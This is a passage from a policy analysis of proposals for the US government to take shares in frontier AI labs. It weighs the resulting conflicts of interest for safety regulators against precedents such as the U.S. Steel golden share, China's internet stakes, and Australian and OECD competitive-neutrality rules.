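The government would lose more in corporate tax than the $6.5 billion it would lose on its shares. If the labs' shareholders lose $130 billion because they expect lower after-tax profits, expected pre-tax profits must have fallen by about $165 billion, and the Treasury would eventually lose about $35 billion in revenue. The shares would therefore add roughly 19 percent to the loss the government already faces. That is a real increase, but a government that can regulate fairly despite losing $35 billion can probably do so despite losing another $6.5 billion, unless the shares also bring new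 political pressure.

OpenAI's April plan allowed the fund to own companies outside AI as well, a partial remedy that the July version seems to lack. If the fund sold four-fifths of its lab shares and bought shares across the rest of the economy, the same safety rule would cost it $1.3 billion on its lab shares. It would also gain if the rule prevented a cyberattack on banks or manufacturers that it partly owned. But the public would give up most of its special claim on the labs' growth, which supporters want the fund to provide.

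### Labs outside the fund

OpenAI is the only American lab known to have offered shares. Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said in June that the company had not spent much time on the idea, according to *Meta not focused on Trump’s idea for government ownership of AI* (2026). Microsoft also showed little interest, according to eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*. Anthropic, which was reportedly not in talks with the administration, declined to comment to Reuters, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake*. Google's parent Alphabet and SpaceX, which owns xAI, did not immediately respond to questions about the July report, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026).

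Joining has also become more expensive. SiliconANGLE (2026) valued 5 percent of Anthropic at $48.25 billion in July, and the same stake would be worth $87.5 billion at the November price. Anthropic now has public shareholders, and its board would have to explain to them why giving away that much was good for the company.

If some labs refuse, the government again has an incentive to favor the labs it partly owns. Suppose OpenAI and Meta join while Anthropic and Google stay out. The government then gains $500 million whenever a decision moves $10 billion from Anthropic to OpenAI, as it would if it owned shares only in OpenAI. Officials who had asked every lab to join might also hold Anthropic's refusal against it.

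Congress could make every large lab contribute, as Senator Sanders's bill for a 50 percent public stake would. But even a voluntary fund faces legal and political obstacles. Quartz (2026) reported in June that no one had worked out how an AI company could legally transfer shares to the government. The 2025 law that created Trump accounts limits them to funds that track broad indexes of American shares, so Congress would have to amend that law before the accounts could hold OpenAI shares directly.

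Support in the Senate was weak in June, even among Republicans who want tighter rules for AI. Josh Hawley of Missouri said he was not "a huge fan of the government owning industry", according to NOTUS's *Senate Republicans Break With Trump On His AI Equity Idea*. Trump had ordered plans for a national wealth fund in February 2025, but Semafor reported that officials dropped the broader idea later that year over concerns about the national debt.

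A law that covered every large lab would still leave out startups. Suppose an expensive licensing test kept a new company from taking $10 billion in value from the labs in the fund. The government would gain $500 million even if the test did nothing for safety. Universal Asset Owners also predicts that a fund would raise barriers for firms outside it.

Altman's yearly share tax would bring in new companies once they grew large enough, but it would not keep the stakes equal. If each company gave the fund new shares every year amounting to 2.5 percent of its total, the fund would own about 22 percent of a lab after ten years of contributions and about 5 percent of a lab after two. The fund would gain roughly $1.7 billion whenever a decision moved $10 billion in value from the newer lab to the older one. A single contribution, due when a company first passes the threshold, would avoid this problem.

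Open-weight developers are harder to include. They publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can download and run the models. Some of these developers are foreign, and others are nonprofits with no shares to give. Even where the government could get a stake, it would not restore the balance, because most of the benefit of a free model goes to its users. Suppose a free model saves businesses $10 billion and lowers the value of the labs in the fund by $10 billion, while its developer becomes only $1 billion more valuable. If the government owns 5 percent of each lab and of the developer, it still loses $450 million. It therefore has a financial reason to find free models dangerous, and this bias would be hard to detect because some of them may really be dangerous.

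### Keeping the stakes passive

The simplest way to keep the government from running the labs is to give it non-voting shares, which carry a claim on profits but no say in choosing directors. The Commerce Department's promise to vote with Intel's board on most matters is weaker, because it helps the current managers if other shareholders want to replace them. If a fund had to hold voting shares, it could split its votes in the same proportions as the other shareholders' votes, which would leave the result unchanged.

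Outside managers could hold the shares under a contract that fixed the fund's percentage of each lab and barred them from using the government's test results to trade. This would stop a president from selling one lab's shares to punish it. Everyone would know that the fund owned 5 percent of every leading lab, whereas a blind trust keeps politicians from knowing what they own.

Fixed payout rules would keep politicians from choosing the size of the dividend before an election. Suppose the fund held 5 percent stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, together worth $130 billion, and paid out 5 percent of its average value over the previous five years. Each of the country's roughly 130 million households would eventually get about $50 a year. A safety rule that cost the fund $6.5 billion would affect just one of the five years in the next average, so it would reduce the next payment by only 50 cents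 per household, which few voters would notice.

The fund would also need cash to pay those dividends. Fortune (2026) asked how the government would earn income from AI investments, which is hard to answer while labs such as OpenAI are losing money. The fund might have to sell shares every year. To keep its stakes equal, it would have to sell the same fraction of each stake, which would be difficult while OpenAI remained private.

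A payout rule is also only as secure as the law behind it. In 2016 Alaska's governor, Bill Walker, vetoed about half the money for that year's dividend, and the state supreme court upheld the veto in 2017. Congress could change a federal payout rule as easily as it passed one.

The government still has a financial interest under passive terms, but officials might care less about it if the payments were smoothed and kept out of departmental budgets. If the AI dividend became large and popular, though, voters might oppose rules that threatened it. Universal Asset Owners expected the dividend to build a constituency for AI profits. Passivity also has a safety drawback, since a fund without votes could not press a lab's board to hold back a dangerous model.

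## The case for using voting shares to make labs safer

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to have the votes that a passive fund would give up. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, he thinks Altman's proposals do not go far enough because the public also needs "the ability to stand up and say no" to harmful AI. People who share this view think an owner can see and stop things that a regulator cannot. They do not want shares to replace tests and fines.

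### Half the shares and half the votes

Sanders introduced the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act in the Senate on June 18, 2026. It would tax AI companies once, in shares instead of cash. Each company would issue new shares to a federal fund until the fund owned half the company. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, so the existing owners would keep their shares but own half as much of the business. Whenever the company later issued shares to investors or employees, it would have to give the fund the same number for free.

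The fund would get half of each class of shares. Otherwise it could own half of a company while a founder with high-vote shares, such as Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, still controlled it.

The levy would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI, including data centers, chips, advanced robotics and models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. A company with other businesses would have 90 days to split off its AI business. Sanders's office valued the fund at $7 trillion in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Half of OpenAI and Anthropic is worth only about $1.3 trillion at the valuations above, so most of the fund would have to come from other companies, including chipmakers.

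The bill uses gross receipts only to decide which companies must hand over shares. R Street Institute's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* misreads it as a tax on those receipts, and objects that labs would have less money to reinvest. But the levy would make it harder to raise money, which is a serious problem for a lab that burns tens of billions of dollars a year. An investor who paid for 10 million new shares would see another 10 million go to the fund for nothing, and would therefore offer less.

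Under the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI, inside the Treasury, would vote the fund's shares. The president would nominate the commissioners from lists supplied by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party. They would serve five years, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. According to the sponsor's summary, a commissioner would have "AI safety expertise", but the bill requires only experience in developing, deploying or governing AI, so an executive who had left a lab more than two years earlier could fill that seat.

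The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The bill does not rank these goals, so commissioners would have to decide how many jobs or how much revenue to give up for a safer model.

The commission could block decisions by using its half of the votes, since the bill gives it no separate veto. Half is enough to defeat a proposal that needs a majority, but not to pass one. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, a New York Times op-ed, Sanders wrote that the government would also have equal representation on each company's board. If a lab's rules required board approval for every release, the government's directors could stop a release by voting against it. If the rules let managers release a model unless the board objected, those directors would need one more vote to stop it. So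 the commission might first have to persuade a private director or shareholder to help change the rules.

Elizabeth Wilkins and Todd Tucker of the Roosevelt Institute, a left-leaning think tank, defend a version of the Sanders plan in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (2026). They point out that voters do not elect OpenAI's board and have no say in whether a model is designed to favor engagement over accuracy. Board seats would let public officials steer such choices from inside the company, and would work faster than antitrust suits or grant programs, which can take years. Wilkins and Tucker care more about democratic control than about catastrophic accidents, but officials could use the same votes to hold back a dangerous model.

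Advocates' main precedent is Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which owns shares in more than 7,000 companies and uses its votes to limit executive pay and press for net-zero emissions by 2050. The fund shows that a state can vote its shares for public purposes. But it offers little evidence about whether a state can fairly regulate companies it partly owns, because it invests only outside Norway, mostly in companies that Norwegian officials do not license or inspect.

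### What a director sees and a regulator does not

A safety regulator depends heavily on what a lab discloses. By the time testers receive a model under the June executive order, the lab has already paid to train it and may have promised it to customers. The testers can examine the model, but they may never learn what the lab's safety staff thought of it or which experiments the lab cut to save time.

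A director can see a lab's plans much earlier than a regulator can. Suppose a lab intends to let a new model run its own research for three months before anyone outside tests it. If no rule requires the lab to report this, a regulator may find out only afterwards. A director who sees the project in a budget can ask what limits the model will have while limits are still easy to add. The director can also vote against the plan without showing that it breaks any law.

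Economists have studied a more general form of this argument. In 1987 David Sappington and Joseph Stiglitz showed that, under ideal conditions, a government could auction the right to run a business and write the contract so that the private owner served the public's goals, which would leave public ownership with no added benefit. In practice no contract covers every situation, and a government can usually step in more easily when it owns the business. That advantage seems likely to apply to frontier AI, since nobody can list in advance everything a new model might do.

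Ownership also changes how managers behave. *Privatization and Incentives* (Laffont and Tirole, 1991) compares the drawbacks of regulated private companies and government-owned ones. Managers of a regulated private company answer to shareholders and a regulator who want different things. Managers of a government-owned company avoid that conflict but have less reason to make investments that the government might later divert to its own ends. The Sanders bill would leave labs with some of both problems, because private investors would still own half of each lab and managers might hesitate to spend billions on a model that commissioners could shelve. The American Action Forum fears that consumers would lose new products as a result, though people who want AI to slow down might count that hesitation as a benefit.

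Laffont (1994), in *Comment on "Public Versus Regulated Private Enterprise," by Willig*, doubted that a government learns more about a company by owning it. France's Finance Ministry said it knew less about some companies after the state nationalized them. As private companies, they had to give the ministry information to justify their subsidies, but once they were nationalized, their directors could use political connections to go straight to the president. The same could happen at a partly state-owned lab, especially since Altman already takes his proposals to the president.

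Directors can also be poorly informed about the company they oversee. Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023, later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. When the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, that month, nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and he was back within days. A commission with its own staff and half the votes would be in a stronger position than that board, but it also could not stop researchers from quitting.

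Governments can place inspectors inside a company without buying shares. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations them at every operating nuclear power plant, and bank examiners work inside the largest banks. Congress could put inspectors in AI labs and require the labs to show them training plans. Supporters of ownership can reply that directors can vote down a lawful plan they dislike, while an inspector can only report it. That is a fair reply, but it rests the case for ownership more on control than on information. A licensing law could give a regulator similar control over releases, though probably not over a lab's budget or choice of executives.

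### Duties, dividends and secrets

American company law normally requires directors to serve the company and its shareholders, so a public director who blocked a profitable model might face a lawsuit. Sanders's bill would let public directors put the commission's goals ahead of the company's financial interests, and nobody could sue them for doing so. If Congress passed that clause and the courts upheld it, the risk of lawsuits would be a much weaker objection to using voting shares for safety.

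The bill does much less to get information to safety regulators. It does not require the public directors to pass what they learn to CAISI or any other testing body. The commission would publish its votes every quarter and a report on its boardroom work every year, but the report would leave out material nonpublic information. So the commission might know about a dangerous project while the government's own testers did not.

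The more a director appointed by the government tells regulators about a lab's plans, the harder it is for rival labs to trust those regulators. Suppose the director learns that OpenAI's next model is two months late and tells the officials who schedule Anthropic's tests. Those officials would then know how much a delay to Anthropic would help OpenAI, the lab in which the government holds shares.

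The problem is worse when the government has a seat at only one lab. If that lab were OpenAI, officials would hear its engineers explain why a worrying test result was harmless, but would have only paperwork from Anthropic. They might trust OpenAI more because they knew it better, or be harder on it because they had seen its internal quarrels. Under the Sanders bill, the government would have directors at every large lab, which would remove much of this imbalance.

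The bill forbids the commission to vote its shares in a way that coordinates how rival companies compete, so that it can't run the labs as a cartel. This is a sensible protection for customers, but it could defeat one of the bill's purposes. Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, and a lab that slows down alone may lose customers to the others. If the commission voted to delay similar models at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, it would arguably be coordinating them. A court might allow this for public safety, but the bill has no explicit exception for it. A regulator could impose the same delay on every lab through a general rule.

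Financial incentives could also make the commission less cautious. Sanders's office expects the fund to pay out 5 percent of its value each year, which would be $350 billion on a $7 trillion fund, or more than $1,000 per person. Sanders told reporters that the money would come from the companies' dividends, but admitted that many of the companies do not make a profit. Wilkins and Tucker expect dividends only in the tens of billions. If dividends came to $50 billion, each person would get about $150, and politicians who had promised $1,000 would have a reason to push the labs for profits. A 50 percent stake in every lab would also give the government ten times the financial interest in the industry's total value that a 5 percent stake would.

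Supporters can point to several protections. Commissioners could not own shares in the companies, and could not work for one until five years after leaving the commission. The bill bars the fund from bailing out a failing AI company, and its list of goals does not include raising the share price. The fund would cover the commission's operating costs, but these would be tiny compared with even a much smaller fund. The promised payments seem the greater danger, but Congress could reduce it by promising less. Wilkins and Tucker already treat the money as a fairly small part of the case.

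### What governments did with a veto

The U.S. Steel golden share shows how quickly a government can use power inside a company. U.S. Steel needs President Trump's consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, change its name, send production or jobs abroad, close factories or reincorporate overseas (Fortune, 2025). In the Granite City dispute, Commerce Secretary Lutnick called the company's chief executive and said he would not let production stop (Fortune, 2025). The company gave in within days. The White House said it had acted "with the threat of" using the golden share (Transport Topics, 2025), so the president never had to use it formally.

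Wilkins and Tucker count this as a success for public ownership, although they say the government forced the plant to reopen, when it actually stopped the company from idling it. The episode supports their claim about speed, but the government's aim was to protect production and jobs in Illinois. In August 2025, a month before the Granite City dispute, an explosion at U.S. Steel's coke plant in Clairton, Pennsylvania, killed two workers. Fortune's list of consent rights does not mention plant safety, and the administration is not known to have used the golden share to demand safer plants.

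The golden share also gave one official two roles. In November 2025 Trump named William Kimmitt, the under secretary of commerce for international trade, to exercise the veto, and put another Commerce official on the board, according to AIST's *Trump Appoints Two Commerce Officials to Oversee U.S. Steel Golden Share Agreement* (2025). Kimmitt's agency calculates antidumping duties on imported steel. Those duties help U.S. Steel's American rivals too, so his dual role is not evidence of favoritism. But power over one company can affect a competitor. Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026) reported that the agreement was complicating union negotiations at Cleveland-Cliffs as well as at U.S. Steel.

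Supporters of the Sanders bill can fairly object that Trump's veto is a poor model of their commission. He holds the veto personally while he is president. The commission would have members from both parties, publish its votes and have a legal duty to consider public safety. Wilkins and Tucker admit that a timid government might never oppose managers and that a corrupt one might use its votes to enrich the president's family. They want Congress to oversee the government's votes as it oversees regulation. Such oversight might have exposed a formal vote against a safety measure, but Lutnick got his way by phone, without a formal vote.

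China's golden shares in internet companies are a closer precedent for AI. A state fund set up by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, and the Finance Ministry has bought 1 percent stakes in subsidiaries of large internet companies. At a Weibo subsidiary, the stake came with one of three board seats and a veto over certain content decisions. In 2021 a company partly owned by the fund took 1 percent and a board seat at a ByteDance subsidiary that held licenses for Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Stakes this small bring in little money. Their main use seems to be control over what people can read and watch, which the regulator was already pursuing without shares.

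ByteDance also makes Doubao, one of China's most popular chatbots, and the regulator linked to its shares decides whether Doubao and its rivals may launch. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether this has helped ByteDance, because the regulator publishes too little about how it compares applications. A golden share does not protect a company from punishment, since the regulator fined Weibo 3 million yuan in December 2021, more than a year after the fund bought its stake. But the fine was for illegal content, which the stake was meant to help control, so it does not show how the regulator would treat a company whose misconduct served the state's aims.

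## The case that separating the owner from the regulator is enough

China's internet regulator could fine Weibo, and it also helped set up the fund that bought a stake in Weibo's business. Many competition officials would object to that overlap rather than to state ownership itself. Their remedy is structural separation, in which one public body holds the shares, another regulates, and neither answers to the other.

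In the formula G(d), equal stakes change s, the fraction of each lab the government owns. Separation is meant to reduce w, the weight regulators give to the shares, to zero. Anthropic and Google wouldn't have to give away any shares, so separation could work even if the government owned part of only one lab. It would also protect startups and open-weight developers, which a fund for the large labs leaves out.

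### Australia's rules for government businesses

Australian governments developed much of this approach in the 1990s, as their businesses increasingly competed with private ones, Australia later told the OECD (2015). In 1993, a review led by Fred Hilmer, a management professor, recommended a national competition policy. The federal, state and territory governments signed the Competition Principles Agreement in April 1995, according to the Australian Treasury (2019). They promised competitive neutrality between public and private businesses, but did not promise to sell any of their own.

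The National Competition Council's *Competitive neutrality reform* (1997) listed the advantages that government businesses might have. Some paid no tax or were exempt from environmental laws, and many could borrow cheaply because lenders expected the government to rescue them. Under the reform agreement, significant government businesses would pay full taxes or an equivalent, pay a fee to offset their cheap borrowing, and follow the regulations that private companies normally follow. The federal government paid states that showed satisfactory progress.

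In Australia, a competitor that thinks a federal business has an unfair advantage can complain to an office inside the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser. One early case resembles a dispute over AI safety rules. According to the Commission's *Competitive neutrality investigations*, the office investigated whether the aviation safety regulator was helping the Bureau of Meteorology by keeping a New Zealand competitor out of the aviation forecast market.

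The Australian Business Growth Fund, a later case, is more useful for judging small government stakes. It invests in small and medium-sized companies. The federal government committed A$100 million of the first A$540 million, about 18.5 percent, and banks committed the rest. Banks normally had to hold a dollar of their safest capital for every dollar of shares they bought, but the banking regulator required only about 26 cents for this fund. A rival financier, OnMarket BookBuilds, complained that the fund got this concession because the government was a shareholder.

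The Australian Government Competitive Neutrality Complaints Office's *Draft Findings regarding the Australian Business Growth Fund* (2021) concluded that even a minority government stake is enough to bring a business under competitive neutrality policy. If the policy covered only wholly owned businesses, a government could escape it by bringing in a token private partner.

The office then asked whether the regulator would have treated the fund the same way without the government's shares. The regulator had told the banks in a letter that "the inclusion of the Australian Government as a founding shareholder" supported special treatment, which looked bad. But the office found no breach, because the regulator had settled on the provisional treatment before the government committed to buying shares, and similar funds in Britain and Canada got comparable treatment with no government shareholder,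 according to the Productivity Commission's *Briefing Senate Estimates November 2022* (2022).

Someone investigating a complaint from Anthropic could look for the same kinds of evidence. Britain's AI Security Institute tests some of the same models as CAISI, and the British government has no known shares in a frontier lab. If the British testers had no concerns about a model that CAISI held back, CAISI would need to explain why its judgment differed.

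The Australian test, however, counts only influence that comes from the shareholding itself. Government support for the fund did influence the banking regulator, but the Productivity Commission treated that as support for a policy. By that reasoning, a regulator that was lenient with OpenAI because the president wanted a national champion would pass the test, even if he had bought the shares for the same reason.

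The case also took about 14 months, long enough for a lab to release several models. The banking regulator lacked full records to support some of its claims, which made the investigation harder, and the complaints office has no power to demand documents. The office also cannot make anyone act on its findings, and the policy has no penalties for government businesses that break it. In November 2022 the office found that NBN Co, the state-owned broadband company, had a A$300 million advantage related to cheap borrowing. Nearly two years later the office knew of no response, according to the Productivity Commission's *Revitalising National Competition Policy* (2024).

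Australia's governments renewed the policy in November 2024. Their *Intergovernmental Agreement on National Competition Policy* requires them to publish investigation reports but only encourages them to publish their responses. Its rule on public monopolies is much stricter and allows no exceptions. A government must remove any power a public monopoly has to regulate its industry before opening the monopoly's market to competition. That stops a company from regulating its rivals, but a minister could still oversee both the company and its regulator.

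### The OECD's two sets of rules

The OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich countries, adopted a Recommendation on Competitive Neutrality in 2021, the text of which appears in the Council of the European Union's *EU’s adherence to OECD Council Recommendations in the area of Competition Policy* (2025). Under the Recommendation, governments should enforce regulations on every company in a market, whoever owns it, "with equal rigour, appropriate deadlines and equivalent transparency". This would rule out clearing OpenAI's models for release faster than comparable Anthropic ones, however few OpenAI shares the government held.

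Under the recommendation, governments should also run open, fair competitions for their contracts and avoid investing in companies on non-market terms. But it isn't legally binding, and governments may depart from it for "overriding Public Policy Objectives". For a frontier model, they could easily cite national security.

The recommendation calls for equal treatment but leaves governments to decide how to achieve it for most companies. The rule on separating owners from regulators comes from the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* (2024). The guidelines warn that a state is both a player and an arbitrator if it makes policy for an industry, regulates it and owns companies in it. They therefore say that the officials who hold the shares should be separate from those who regulate the industry or make policy for it, and from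 any department that is a major customer of the company.

The guidelines go well beyond separation:

- **Regulation:** A state-owned company should get no exemptions from the law or its enforcement. Competitors should be able to take the company or the state to court without fear of retaliation.
- **Finance:** The company should borrow and raise capital on market terms and earn returns comparable to its private competitors'. It should not get data, land or energy on better terms than they do, a rule that could matter a great deal to an AI lab.
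- **Procurement:** When the company bids for public contracts, the competition should be open and the selection criteria objective.
- **Disclosure:** The company should publish any financial help from the state and any significant transactions with it. The body that holds the shares should report on its whole portfolio every year.

The OECD calls separation a "fundamental prerequisite" for a level playing field, which is weaker than calling it enough. It also disagrees with people who want passive stakes, because it thinks a shareholder that is too passive lets managers serve themselves. It wants the state to vote its shares and help choose directors while staying out of daily management. Separation makes this active role safer, at least in theory, because the officials who want the company to do well have no power over its competitors.

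### Laws and treaties that bind

In telecoms, separation has become a legal duty. European governments opened their phone markets to competition while many still owned the old monopoly, and new companies needed access to the monopoly's network. Article 6 of the EU's telecoms code, Directive 2018/1972, requires national regulators to be legally distinct from and functionally independent of every telecoms company. A country that keeps "ownership or control" of a telecoms company must also separate its regulatory work from its work as owner.

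The EU's AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers independently and without bias, but it has no equivalent rule on which part of government may hold shares in a lab.

The World Trade Organization's 1996 reference paper on telecoms binds the members that included it in their trade commitments. Whether or not the state owns any shares, the regulator must be separate from, and not accountable to, any supplier of basic telecoms services, and must treat all market participants impartially. Read literally, the paper requires separation only from the suppliers, so a ministry that held shares in a phone company could still regulate the industry if it did so impartially.

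Two trade agreements extend the duty of impartiality to other industries. The CPTPP is a Pacific agreement whose members include Japan, Canada, Australia and, since 2024, Britain. The USMCA covers the United States, Mexico and Canada. Both require a body that regulates a state-owned enterprise to treat all the companies it regulates impartially, including private ones. Under a CPTPP footnote, a regulator's impartiality depends on its pattern or practice, so a single suspicious decision would probably not prove a breach.

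These clauses apply only if the regulator oversees at least one state-owned enterprise, and both agreements define that term mainly by majority ownership. The thresholds differ across these texts.

| Text | Ownership it covers | Would a passive 5 or 10 percent stake count? | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian policy | Part ownership of a significant business, as the complaints office interprets it | Yes | No penalties |
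| OECD recommendation, 2021 | Equal enforcement for every company; special rules for companies the state controls | Yes for equal enforcement, no for the special rules | Not binding |
| OECD guidelines, 2024 | A majority of votes, or equivalent control | No | Not binding |
| EU telecoms code | "Ownership or control", with no percentage | Unclear | Binding, but only for telecoms |
| WTO reference paper | No ownership test | It applies whatever the stake | Binding on members that accepted it, but only for telecoms |
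| CPTPP | More than 50 percent of shares or votes, or power to appoint most of the board | No | Binding on members |
| USMCA | The same, or control through a smaller stake | No | Binding on members |

### Why a small stake escapes

The US government's 9.9 percent stake in Intel is too small to meet any majority test in the table, and because the stake is passive, it would be hard to call it control. A 5 percent stake in OpenAI on similar terms would fall outside the tests too. No text in the table would then bind the government to separate the people who held the shares from the people who tested OpenAI's rivals.

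The OECD guidelines say that whether a golden share amounts to control depends on the powers it carries. The golden share in U.S. Steel gives President Trump broad vetoes, so the guidelines might cover that company even though the government gains no money when it does well. They might not cover Intel, whose success earns the government billions.

The Sanders fund would own exactly half of each lab, just short of the "more than 50 percent" threshold in both trade agreements. The labs would probably still count as state-owned under the USMCA, because half the votes and half the board seats would give the government a good deal of control.

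A control threshold makes sense for the problems these texts mainly address. A government can order a company it controls to keep a loss-making factory open or charge artificially low prices, and lenders may assume it will pay the company's debts. These problems are much smaller when the government owns only 5 percent. But a regulator's conflict of interest depends on how much money the state has at stake as well as how much control it has. The guidelines would require separation if a government owned 51 percent of a startup worth $1 billion, but not if it owned 5 percent of OpenAI. Yet a decision that raised the company's value by 1 percent would add $5.1 million to the government's stake in the startup, compared with $426 million for the OpenAI stake at the March valuation.

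American law is much stricter about officials' own investments than about the government's. A CAISI employee with $20,000 of Anthropic's publicly traded shares would generally have to stay out of decisions about the company, because the usual exemption only covers holdings up to $15,000. No comparable rule applies to a department with a $42.6 billion holding.

The simplest fix would be to drop the control test for this one purpose. A law could bar any public body that tests, licenses or investigates labs, or buys large amounts of AI, from holding any shares in a lab. The lab could still count as private for every other purpose, so it would not have to follow the other rules for state-owned enterprises.

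Governments should also settle how to separate the owner from the regulator before they buy shares. The Productivity Commission noted that a breach is harder to correct in a partly owned business, because the government has contracts with private shareholders. OpenAI's other investors might have a contractual right to object if a later administration wanted to change the terms of the stake.

### What would have to leave the Commerce Department

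The Commerce Department holds the Intel shares, runs export controls, and houses the AI testers at CAISI. The office that managed the CHIPS Act grants, part of which became the Intel stake, began inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI.

Datta's *Evaluating a new tool* gives an example of the existing conflict. If Intel designed a cutting-edge chip, the government would gain as a shareholder from sales to China, even though both political parties have long wanted to limit such sales.

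If Commerce also held 5 percent of OpenAI, it would have a similar conflict whenever CAISI tested a rival's model or export officials considered restricting a rival's foreign sales. Under the OECD's approach, the department could not keep both the shares and these powers.

Moving the export control regulators would be slow because Congress would have to rewrite the 2018 law, which gives most of its powers to the secretary of commerce. CAISI would be easier to move, but it would lose its close ties to the institute's measurement experts. The shares are the obvious thing to move, especially since Congress would probably have to authorize an OpenAI deal anyway and could name another holder in the same law.

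The Pentagon would be a poor choice to hold the shares because it buys a lot of AI and includes the NSA. The Treasury looks better, but it chairs the committee that reviews foreign investment in American companies for security risks, so it could influence which foreign investors were allowed to put money into OpenAI's rivals.

A separate board would avoid most of these conflicts. The Federal Retirement Thrift Investment Board oversees funds that own shares in thousands of companies on behalf of federal employees, and the law forbids it to vote those shares. Congress could create a similar board for shares in labs, but it would also need to keep CAISI's test results from that board. Otherwise the board could sell OpenAI shares after learning that the company's next model had failed a test, and rivals would worry about what else the board knew.

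Moving the shares from one department to the other would meet the usual definition of structural separation, because the secretaries of commerce and the treasury don't answer to each other. But both answer to the president, and a president who wanted OpenAI to do well could still call the secretary of commerce about a rival's review.

Congress could try to prevent this by giving CAISI's director a fixed term and letting the president dismiss the director only for misconduct. Supreme Court decisions since 2020 have made such protections harder to defend, particularly for an agency with a single head. A rule requiring CAISI to publish the length of every review and the reason for any delay would be easier to defend in court, and it would at least create a record of interference.

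The government could also limit how long it owned the shares. Datta suggests that some government stakes should be the first shares sold when a company goes public, and that the sale should be as automatic as possible so that no official chooses when to sell. OpenAI plans to list its shares in 2027, so a rule like this could end the conflict soon after it began. The public would get the money from the sale but would give up any later gains, which are the main reason supporters want the stake.

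### The British department

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology hosts both the AI Security Institute and the Sovereign AI Unit, so the same minister is responsible for testing AI models and investing in AI companies. The department also includes the Government Digital Service, which builds and buys technology for the rest of government. The department could therefore be a young company's investor, tester and customer at once.

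The conflict is much smaller than it would be at Commerce, because the unit mainly backs young firms and the institute cannot stop anyone from releasing a model. If the unit paid £20 million for 10 percent of a British startup, and a favorable report from the institute raised the startup's value by a quarter, the government would gain £5 million, which few ministers would notice. They might care more about being able to say they had backed a British success.

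The separation rule in the OECD guidelines and the impartiality clause in the CPTPP would not apply to a minority stake like this, so Britain would have to separate the owner from the regulator by choice. It could do so fairly easily, because UK Government Investments, a company owned by the Treasury, already looks after many of the state's shareholdings. In some cases, however, it manages shares that a department still owns, which would leave the science minister with an interest in the startup. The department would have to transfer ownership of the shares as well as their management.

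The British Business Bank has more experience with young companies, but it belongs to the Department for Business and Trade, whose minister appoints the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority. Moving the shares to the bank would take them away from the AI testers but put them closer to the merger regulator.

Parliament could instead leave the shares where they are and make the AI Security Institute an independent body with its own board and budget. That would cost more and take longer, and it may not be worthwhile for a few startup investments. The case for it would be much stronger if the institute gained the power to block releases, or if the unit started buying shares in a frontier lab.

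## Do safety regulators go easier on firms the state owns?

Separating the owner from the regulator is worth the trouble only if regulators would otherwise favor the company the state owns. Studies of pollution and safety enforcement provide some evidence on whether they do. But most cover companies or utilities that a government owns outright, and few show whether any leniency comes from a desire to protect the state's money or a reluctance to punish fellow officials.

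### American power plants, hospitals and water utilities

In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro (2016) compared public and private facilities that do the same work under the same laws. They collected reported violations and penalties for 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act (2000 to 2011) and for 4,277 large water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act (2010 to 2013). Governments owned 11 percent of the power plants, 18 percent of the hospitals and 89 percent of the water utilities.

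"When Governments Regulate Governments" predicts that public facilities will break the rules more often than private ones. A city has to find the money for new pollution equipment through politics, while a private company can usually pass the cost on to its customers. The paper also predicts that regulators will be gentler with public facilities. Regulators may see public managers as colleagues, and a public agency is more likely than a private company to win an appeal to a court or legislature.

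The regressions compared facilities in the same state and year, and adjusted for earlier violations and local conditions such as poverty and unemployment. The penalty figures cover only facilities that had broken the rules.

| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Air: any violation during the year | 9% more likely | Yes |
| Air: serious, often persistent violation | 20% more likely | Yes |
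| Water: health violations | 14% more | Yes |
| Water: monitoring and reporting violations | 29% more | Yes |
| Air: any sanction after a violation | 1% less likely | No |
| Air: financial penalty after a violation | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Water: formal enforcement after a violation | 3% less likely | No |

There is fairly strong evidence that public facilities break more rules, but weaker evidence that regulators punish them less. Only the gap in air-pollution fines is statistically significant. The published coefficient implies that a public violator's odds of a fine were about 26 percent lower than a private violator's, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 12 to 38 percent. For water utilities, the data fit anything from 46 percent lower odds of formal action to 13 percent higher.

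Konisky and Teodoro reply that statistical significance matters less here because they studied nearly every facility of these kinds, not a sample. That is a fair defense of their findings on these facilities in these years, but it is less useful for predicting how a different regulator would treat a different industry.

Regulators usually worked for a different government from the one that owned the facility. Local governments owned 302 of the 346 public power plants and 3,605 of the 3,797 public water utilities, while state agencies and the federal Environmental Protection Agency enforced the rules. A state inspector who fines a city's power plant doesn't reduce the value of anything the state owns. So the gap in fines probably has little to do with regulators protecting their own government's investment.

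Comparing federal, state and local facilities might show whether it matters that a regulator and a facility belong to the same government. Konisky and Teodoro tried this, but the enforcement results were mixed, probably because some of the groups were small. For example, the federal government owned only 15 of the power plants.

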